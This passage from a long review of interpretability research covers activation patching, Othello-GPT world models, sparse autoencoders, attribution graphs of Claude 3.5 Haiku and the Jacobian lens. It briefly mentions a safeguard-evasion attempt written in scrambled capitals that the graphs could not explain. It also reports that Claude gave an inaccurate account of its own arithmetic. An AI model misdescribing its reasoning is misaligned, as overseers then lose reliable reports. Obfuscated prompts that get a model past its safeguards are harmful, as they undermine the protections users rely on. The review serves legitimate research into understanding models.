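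The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary for the answer. Suppose two attention heads both pass on the information that the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and either is enough to produce "Paris". Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings back "Paris", an effect of 1, but corrupting one head in the clean run has no effect because the other still works. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither head mattered.

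Zhang and Nanda found that results can depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Some earlier research on where models store facts had added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, this gave a clear peak of importance around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another subject, the peak was much less clear. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap. This is a reason to be less sure that the layer-16 peak is a plain fact about the model, though they don't say that the results with noise are wrong.

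### Editing the board

Li and colleagues used the probe to decide how to change Othello-GPT's activations. They chose a square in a position and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe gave a different state for that square, for example black instead of white on E6. They repeated this at each later layer, since information from before the edit would otherwise undo it. Then they compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

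The edit reduced the network's average number of errors by this count from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that only matched move lists to similar ones from training would have nothing to match for those boards.

With the labels "mine" and "yours", Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of edit by adding a single vector at each layer:

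new x = x + α × d

Here d is the probe's direction for the new state and α sets the size of the push. The push reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when the edit changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when it removed a disc. These edits showed that the model's choice of moves depends on the board state that the probe had read from its activations.

Late in a game, the network often finds its legal moves before it has computed the whole board correctly, so the edits do not show that every move depends on the board representation in the same way. Yet when Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 late positions, the average error was still only 0.112. These results suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves and that using the board representation remains one of them.

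### Many partial rules

These early results did not show how the network computes the board state. A person would update the board one move at a time, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this within a forward pass. It would need one layer for each move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves.

Part of the answer is a collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that other researchers had found the year before. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule covers only this corner of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers have to correct the result.

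Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether a certain square is empty. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the rules affect the model's moves. A move to a given square can be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They set the neurons for one such pattern to zero, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second.

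That tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees describe something real in the network. But in about two thirds of the first group, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so something else in the network was supporting it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other researchers have found mechanisms in the network that don't work by such rules.

Othello-GPT represents the board, but it doesn't seem to have learned the rules of Othello in the compact form a person would write down. It is closer to the driver in Yetman's example who gets home by rules that happen to work in her town. Such a network would probably make occasional mistakes in positions its rules cover badly.

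*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Researchers took a network trained on a million games and trained it further to output the whole board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. The network had apparently learned to treat boards with the same legal moves as nearly the same, and its original training did not reward finer distinctions. This does not contradict the 99.6% figure. That figure came from a different network trained on twenty times as many games, and a probe can read details that a network makes little use of when it learns something new.

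The basic finding has held up in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence of the board's layout in seven kinds of model, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, using a method designed to avoid the false correlations that probes can pick up. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games at once. When the rules differed, a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as the probe trained on that other game.

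### Plausible features in networks that have learned nothing

Li and colleagues compared their probes with probes of a random network, but research on sparse autoencoders often omitted such a comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made one in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

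An automatic test similar to Goodfire's scored the features. A language model describes each feature from passages that activate it, and a model then predicts from the description alone whether marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions could not have produced sensible text, but their features were about as easy to describe as those of the trained version.

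A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. They ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word no longer had the same vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. In a random network, "river" always enters as the same vector, and something distinctive about that vector survives the random layers. A feature for "river" found there is real, but it describes the input rather than anything the network has learned.

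The usual scores missed a difference between the trained models and the random copies. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word. In the random copies, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A good description score is therefore weak evidence of anything learned, though the result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The 95% accuracy of Goodfire's neuron descriptions is weak evidence for the same reason. The objection applies much less to Goodfire's harder test, which used the descriptions to repair a damaged model.

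Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The software had made a very large number of comparisons, and at a 5% significance threshold, about one in twenty comparisons of pure noise will pass. Méloux and colleagues got the same kind of result when they looked for sentiment in a random version of BERT, an older language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews.

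That mistake is easy to correct with ordinary statistics. A harder problem is that a pattern can be much stronger than chance and still no stronger than in a random network. They propose a test for this, in which one applies the same method to many random versions of the model and computes

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random versions)

If 3 of 100 random versions matched the trained model, p would be 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match, since 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048.

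They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised versions of the model for each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes of the randomised versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed the test only in the middle layers. The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. Other researchers had taken success at this as a sign of an internal map. For this task, the randomised versions kept the trained word vectors, and those vectors alone let a probe account for about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers clearly improved on the randomised ones only towards the end of the model.

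I would read these results narrowly, as a measure of how much the trained layers add. The words in a review indicate much of its sentiment, so a random network that preserves the words will do well, but the trained model may still use that information. The word vectors in the third task also came from training, so the model learned the geographic information in them, even if its layers did little to compute it.

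Méloux and colleagues regard it as a low bar anyway. They also want researchers to say in advance what question an explanation should answer, and to report how much the explanation changes with different data or settings and which others fit about equally well. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Comparison with random networks would not be enough if the argument in Chughtai and Bushnaq's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* is right. They argue that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed. They add that these may differ from features of the model, which are the ones its later computations use.

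One of their examples is a model that represents red and blue squares and circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's own features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the total strength of the features it uses. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a red square with both gives a penalty of 2. A single "red square" feature that points halfway between them gives a penalty of only 1.41. An autoencoder with room for four features will therefore learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle". These features describe the activations accurately and compactly, but they aren't the ones the model's later layers read.

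In another example, ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. The other nine independent directions in the space of their activations are by-products of the calculation. A researcher who studied only these neurons would find structure in all ten and would have no reason to pick out the sum the next layer uses.

Several people replied that one can intervene on a feature to see whether it affects the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this as some evidence, but object that intervening on a direction close to the model's real feature would also have an effect. This can be a serious problem. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board with probes for black and white, and their edits worked almost as well as later edits with probes for "mine" and "yours" (0.12 errors against 0.10). For any particular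 move, turning a black disc white is the same as changing its owner, so the success of the edits could not show which distinction the network uses.

Another commenter thought the problem mattered less than the title implied, because it would already be very useful to know that a model represents red squares, even if it represents "red" and "square" separately. That seems right for many purposes, such as detecting that a conversation has turned to weapons. The problem matters more for someone trying to follow a computation from layer to layer, since the wrong features will appear to interact in complicated ways. Chughtai and Bushnaq recommend using information from several layers, or from the weights, to choose the features. They doubt that any public method yet handles all their examples, though they say their argument falls short of proof.

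### Claims that fit the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many of these disputes arise because researchers use one kind of evidence to make another kind of claim. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

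| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is present there | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is how the model refuses, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
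| On one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | This is true of that forward pass | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider claims about particular cases largely unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for a precisely specified change, because anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness without the drug. It is still hard to know which alteration amounts to, say, "the model recognising the request as dangerous".

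Careful wording of this kind prevents overstatement but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If every negative review in the data is about a hotel and every positive one is about a restaurant, no analysis of the activations can separate sentiment from topic. Separating them requires new examples, such as a positive review of a hotel. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet near them.

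Testing an explanation on new prompts also catches rules that fit only the quirks of one sample. But how much the test shows depends on what the explanation has to predict. The descriptions of features in random networks were good at predicting when those features would be active. It is much harder to predict by chance what a model will write, or how its output will change after an untried edit.

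Baselines can also change how we should interpret a striking number. In one experiment by Chawla and colleagues, a network learned two versions of Othello with identical rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine of 0.03, so they looked unrelated. Rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible raised the cosine to 0.98. But rotating shuffled directions in the same way gave 0.68, so a result of 0.7 would have been almost no evidence that the two sets were related. When the researchers applied a rotation to the network's activations, moves in one notation led to good predictions in the other, which is stronger evidence than the cosine.

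### States the model never reaches by itself

None of these checks fully deals with the possibility that an intervention can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. The model's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that editing a model's activations can easily push them outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations for some concept all lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that some edits of this type will leave the natural range for almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes. They also tested three common methods on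 real models, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

An edit that moves an activation outside its natural range is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix that ignores the direction of the difference, the result is the same as if the edit had stayed within that range. It is more worrying when an edit changes the output as predicted but does so by activating a different pathway from the one hypothesised, because the experiment then appears to confirm a false hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates that this can happen when part of an activation is changed.

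Something like this may explain part of the difference between noise and swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda examined an attention head that helps a small model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The head normally signals that "John" has occurred twice. When they added noise to the prompt, two of their three measures indicated that the head was harming performance, apparently because the noise had disrupted the head itself. They recommend swapping in similar words, as Niwa and colleagues did with years, so that both runs start from ordinary prompts.

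The Othello edits are open to the same doubt. The boards that no game can reach were a demanding test of whether the network could use an altered board, but they were unnatural by design. Chawla and colleagues pushed the activations at all eight layers, as Nanda and colleagues did, and acknowledge that this may be stronger than necessary. Singh and colleagues set neurons to zero, which *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for studying the models that score responses during training, lists as especially likely to produce abnormal activations. This is probably a milder problem in Othello-GPT, where a neuron that detects a pattern should be near zero whenever the pattern is absent.

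As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural activations when training a method to find the right edit. On a language model with 7 billion weights, the penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They present this as a first step. Even a perfectly natural activation can be out of place, because patching puts it in the middle of another run. After a researcher copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, some parts of the model are processing information about Paris and others about Rome, a combination that perhaps no ordinary prompt would produce.

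## Computations traced from prompt to output

Changing one activation can show that an output depends on it, but a fuller explanation would also cover what produced that activation and how the model used it. One way to look for these steps is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

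### Building an attribution graph

The method starts with a copy of the model in which features replace the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Ameisen and colleagues find the features with a transcoder, the variant of a sparse autoencoder that predicts a component's output from its input. Theirs is "cross-layer", which means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

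output of layer 3 ≈ D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + D₃f₃

Here f₁ lists how active each feature in layer 1 is, and the matrix D₁ turns that list into a contribution to layer 3. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The copy doesn't fully match the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the two had the same top token on only about half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts with easy answers. For each prompt they study, they therefore correct the copy by adding an error term at each layer, which supplies whatever the features missed, and fixing the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The error terms are lists of numbers that nobody can interpret or trace to a cause.

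With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum, so one can work out how much each source contributed:

contribution = activity of the source × weight of its connection

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has three sources, with invented numbers:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
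| Error term | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

"Texas" accounts for half the input, and a fifth of it has no explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these links. A program removes the features and links that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading passages that activate them, and manually group those that have the same role on this prompt.

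The graph describes the copy, which could produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis. They turn a group of features up or down in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might give the same answer because it learned from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow when "Dallas" and "capital" occur together.

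In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing each group in the original model:

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
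| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

Researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the second step, from Texas to Austin, because the prompt still contained "Dallas", and a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the new answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, which supports the first step, from Dallas to Texas.

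The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. The evidence for the shortcut is weaker, because the method may create some shortcuts itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps with the same behaviour, and the usual penalty on active features could push it to do so.

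The intermediate step does not seem to depend on this tool. Arora and colleagues tested the same case in an open model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, using ordinary neurons. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most probable continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a model outputs one token at a time, they expected it to write most of the line before choosing a rhyme for the last word.

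Features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude tended to end the line with "habit", and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

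They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the resulting lines ended with the added word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This is good evidence of planning in a limited sense, meaning that candidates for a later word are active early and influence the words leading up to it. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no feature for some planned words.

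A supporter of the statistical view can explain why a model trained on next-token prediction might learn to plan. Later positions can use information from the line break through attention, so training can favour computation at the line break that makes a later word easier to predict. But good improvisation would have satisfied the training objective equally well and produced the same couplet, so we can't tell from the objective or the couplet whether the model planned.

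### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. In the graph from Ameisen and colleagues, one path combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for "the sum is near 92". A second path combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by almost 5 and still lead to the right answer.

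Between the two digits and the last digit of their sum is a feature for the pair "6 and 9", like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers a and b separately gets an input of the form p(a) + q(b). For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately to the feature's input and the threshold is zero, the inputs for these two pairs must both be positive. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same total, because they contain the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for a pair that doesn't sum to 5. One layer of features therefore can't detect a sum directly, but it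 can detect particular pairs, and a later layer can combine them.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the paths are separate is stronger, because suppressing the approximate features also left the last-digit path intact.

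The "6 and 9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Memorising worked sums is unlikely to explain that change. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which doesn't match the graph.

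### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four open models. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the models answer in a single token, and used activation patching to find the neurons that mattered most to the answer. In Llama3-8B, they could set all but about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, to their average values and the model still got the answer right.

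Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of those results. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but together they narrow it down. The rule for 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and a rule for results ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

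They could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. Switching off the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on the questions it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. They also used the numbers in each question to predict which neurons the model would need to answer it. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. This second test is more convincing because it used the rules to predict which neurons mattered for a particular question.

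Later work found the same components with different methods. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude's version as a "graph of heuristics" because the rules feed into one another in stages. In a 2025 study, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and they proposed a version of the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider their own features broadly consistent with this, although some, such as one for results beginning with 95, don't fit. Researchers have disagreed about the Clock even in tiny networks, so the finding that models combine rough size with remainders is safer than any claim about which procedure they use.

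These results partly support the statistical view. Its supporters often suspect that a model has learned many regularities from text rather than a general procedure, and that seems roughly right for arithmetic in one forward pass. Reliance on many regularities also helps explain the errors. Nikankin and colleagues found that questions Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more applicable rules than those it got right, but the rules gave the right answer slightly less total support.

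There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a small table plus an estimate of the sum covers all of them. The results therefore don't support the cruder idea that models look up a stored answer for each sum. The evidence for the bag of heuristics came from inside the models, since an imperfect version of the school method could also have produced mostly right answers with some errors. Anyone who cites the heuristics in favour of the statistical view is therefore relying on research into internals. The finding applies only to answers given at once, because a model that writes out its working can spread a procedure over many forward passes.

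### Counting characters to end a line

Text from emails, court rulings and old computer files often has lines of a fixed maximum width, so predicting the next token includes predicting line breaks. Barez and colleagues recall that researchers found single neurons that tracked line length in recurrent networks, an older design, about a decade ago. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces the whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Alexander cited this line-breaking study against the statistical view.

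In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding "tin" would bring it to 46 characters, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. It has to compute this without an image of the page or a count of the letters in each token.

Claude first estimates how long the line is so far. Several attention heads in the earliest layers count the tokens since the last line break, multiply by about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. A linear probe could read the result, accounting for 98.5% of its variance, but the model does not store the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions.

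The curve helps the model compare the count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product. If each quantity were a single number, a count of 20 in a 100-character line and a count of 40 in a 50-character line would both give 2,000, although the first line has 80 characters left and the second has 10. If both quantities were instead points on a unit circle, with 2 degrees for each character, the dot product would be the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.94 for the first line and 0.94 for the second.

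Claude's curves are more complicated than a circle, but the same principle applies. Some attention heads rotate the curve for count relative to the curve for width so that they align best when the line is nearly full. Before this rotation, the cosine between the directions for count and width never exceeded about 0.25. Inside such a head it came close to 1, while a random head in the same layer showed almost no pattern. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different rotations.

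Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it is likely to write next. It represents these two lengths in roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where a line ended and one where it didn't, the boundary ranked them correctly about 91% of the time.

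Researchers replaced the information about the count with the average for other counts, which changed whether Claude ended the line. Deleting the six-dimensional part of the activations greatly increased prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

The researchers also used what they had learned to predict a mistake. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into the prose example without changing the length of the line, Claude no longer predicted the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few that lowered it sharply mostly came from code. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more.

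Someone who studied only outputs would have had little reason to try "@@" in a sentence about metals. But the training text explains why the heads respond to "@@", so a good account of this error needs both the training text and the heads.

Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, when they used only probes and patching, partly because they didn't know to separate the current count from the line's width. They later identified the right quantities from features in an attribution graph. They still did not establish how Claude infers the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token.

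Not every similar task has such a neat solution. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested four others, including the depth of nested brackets, in three open models. Similar curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations were more complicated or had no clear shape.

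### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A trained reader can often spot the main mechanisms in a graph in ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but checking that understanding takes longer. That much work may be reasonable for one important answer, but nobody could do it by hand for every answer a commercial model gives.

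Much of the computation remains in the error terms. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reproduced the feed-forward outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%. The loss grows along a chain of features. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph came from sources other than error terms, but they could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

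Graphs can explain much less of the computation when the prompt is unusual. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, Claude refused, but almost all of the graph at the scrambled words consisted of error terms, so it could not show how Claude had recognised the request. People studying attempts to get round a model's safeguards need explanations for prompts like this one.

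The graphs also take the attention weights as given. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the option marked B but does not show how the model picked out 1945. Gurnee and colleagues had to analyse the line-breaking heads separately for this reason.

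Even when features account for the output, they can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Any "say 'during'" group in a graph would therefore be one that a researcher had assembled by hand for that prompt.

The checks on the original model are also fairly coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, at whichever layer gives the largest effect. In a broader test, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected copy and the original, the two diverged increasingly in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

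### Tracing with neurons and weights

Some newer methods avoid learned features. Arora and colleagues trace computations through a model's own neurons, so they don't have to train a transcoder or account for its errors. They tested the method on grammar, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", after which "like" is correct and "likes" is not.

Two tests check whether a set of neurons explains a model's choice of verb. Setting all the other neurons to their average values should leave the model's preference for the right verb as strong as before. Setting only the chosen neurons to their average values should remove that preference. A set of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B passed both tests almost perfectly.

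Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much less useful than learned features. Arora and colleagues got better results from neurons, partly by estimating each neuron's influence more accurately. They also measured the neurons themselves, whereas many earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. But the grammar test used only four short sentence patterns, and the question about state capitals is just as short. Success on these tasks is little evidence that a few hundred neurons could explain a refusal or a long argument.

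Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method for splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. The pieces of each weight matrix add up exactly to the original, and each piece responds to one direction in the activations and writes to another. A second network predicts which pieces a given prompt needs, while training searches for combinations of the other pieces that would change the output. If it finds one, the prediction was wrong, so training adjusts both the pieces and the second network.

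Goodfire applied this to a language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 pieces in its 24 matrices. To explain why the model continues "the princess lost" with "her" and not "his", the researchers traced one path that carries information about gender from "princess" and another that responds to "lost" and promotes words like "her". They also found a piece that responds to the eyes of text emoticons such as ";)". When they edited this piece to promote the letter "o", the model predicted shocked faces for all emoticons. The edit had few side effects, though fine-tuning performed somewhat better.

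Unlike attribution graphs, this method can also break down attention. Goodfire found pairs of pieces, spread over several attention heads, that together make the model attend to the previous token. This could fill one of the largest gaps in the graphs. But Llama3-8B has about 120 times as many weights as Goodfire's model, and Goodfire expects the method will probably need further changes to work on larger models.

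Researchers can also train a model to be easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes OpenAI's attempt, in which each neuron can connect to only a few channels of the residual stream. The set of parts needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This method makes a new model easier to understand but doesn't explain an existing one. The researchers call the work a very ambitious bet in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, and expect "a long path" from these simple behaviours to the complex ones of the most powerful models.

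## Reading content the model does not write down

Attribution graphs are slow to read, and each covers only one prompt. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words more directly. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single tokens, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs. The output of both methods often includes things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the answer depends on those things, an explanation based on the text alone is incomplete.

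### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a refinement of an older method, the logit lens. The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were the final one and the remaining layers added nothing:

logit lens = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, norm is a rescaling step, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. This works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers it often gives gibberish, because the layers after them both add information and change how the model represents it.

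Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, insert a second matrix, J, to stand in for the missing layers:

Jacobian lens = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives how much one number in the final-layer vector changes when one number in the middle-layer vector changes by a tiny amount. For each layer, they compute

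J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) ÷ ∂(h at position t)

The average covers a thousand passages of ordinary text, every position t in each passage, and every t′ from t onwards. Researchers compute J once per layer and can then use it on any prompt.

Later positions matter because a model often retrieves a fact before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A method that looked only for the next word would probably miss "basketball".

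Averaging over many contexts separates what an activation generally makes the model say from what it happens to do on one prompt. Suppose a direction stands for Mars, and a small push along it raises the scores of three words by these invented amounts:

| What the prompt asks for | "Mars" | "red" | "war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet's colour | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The planet's name | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
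| A Roman god and his role | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With only the colour prompt, the lens would label this direction "red", which is the answer, but the average gives "Mars", the step that led to that answer.

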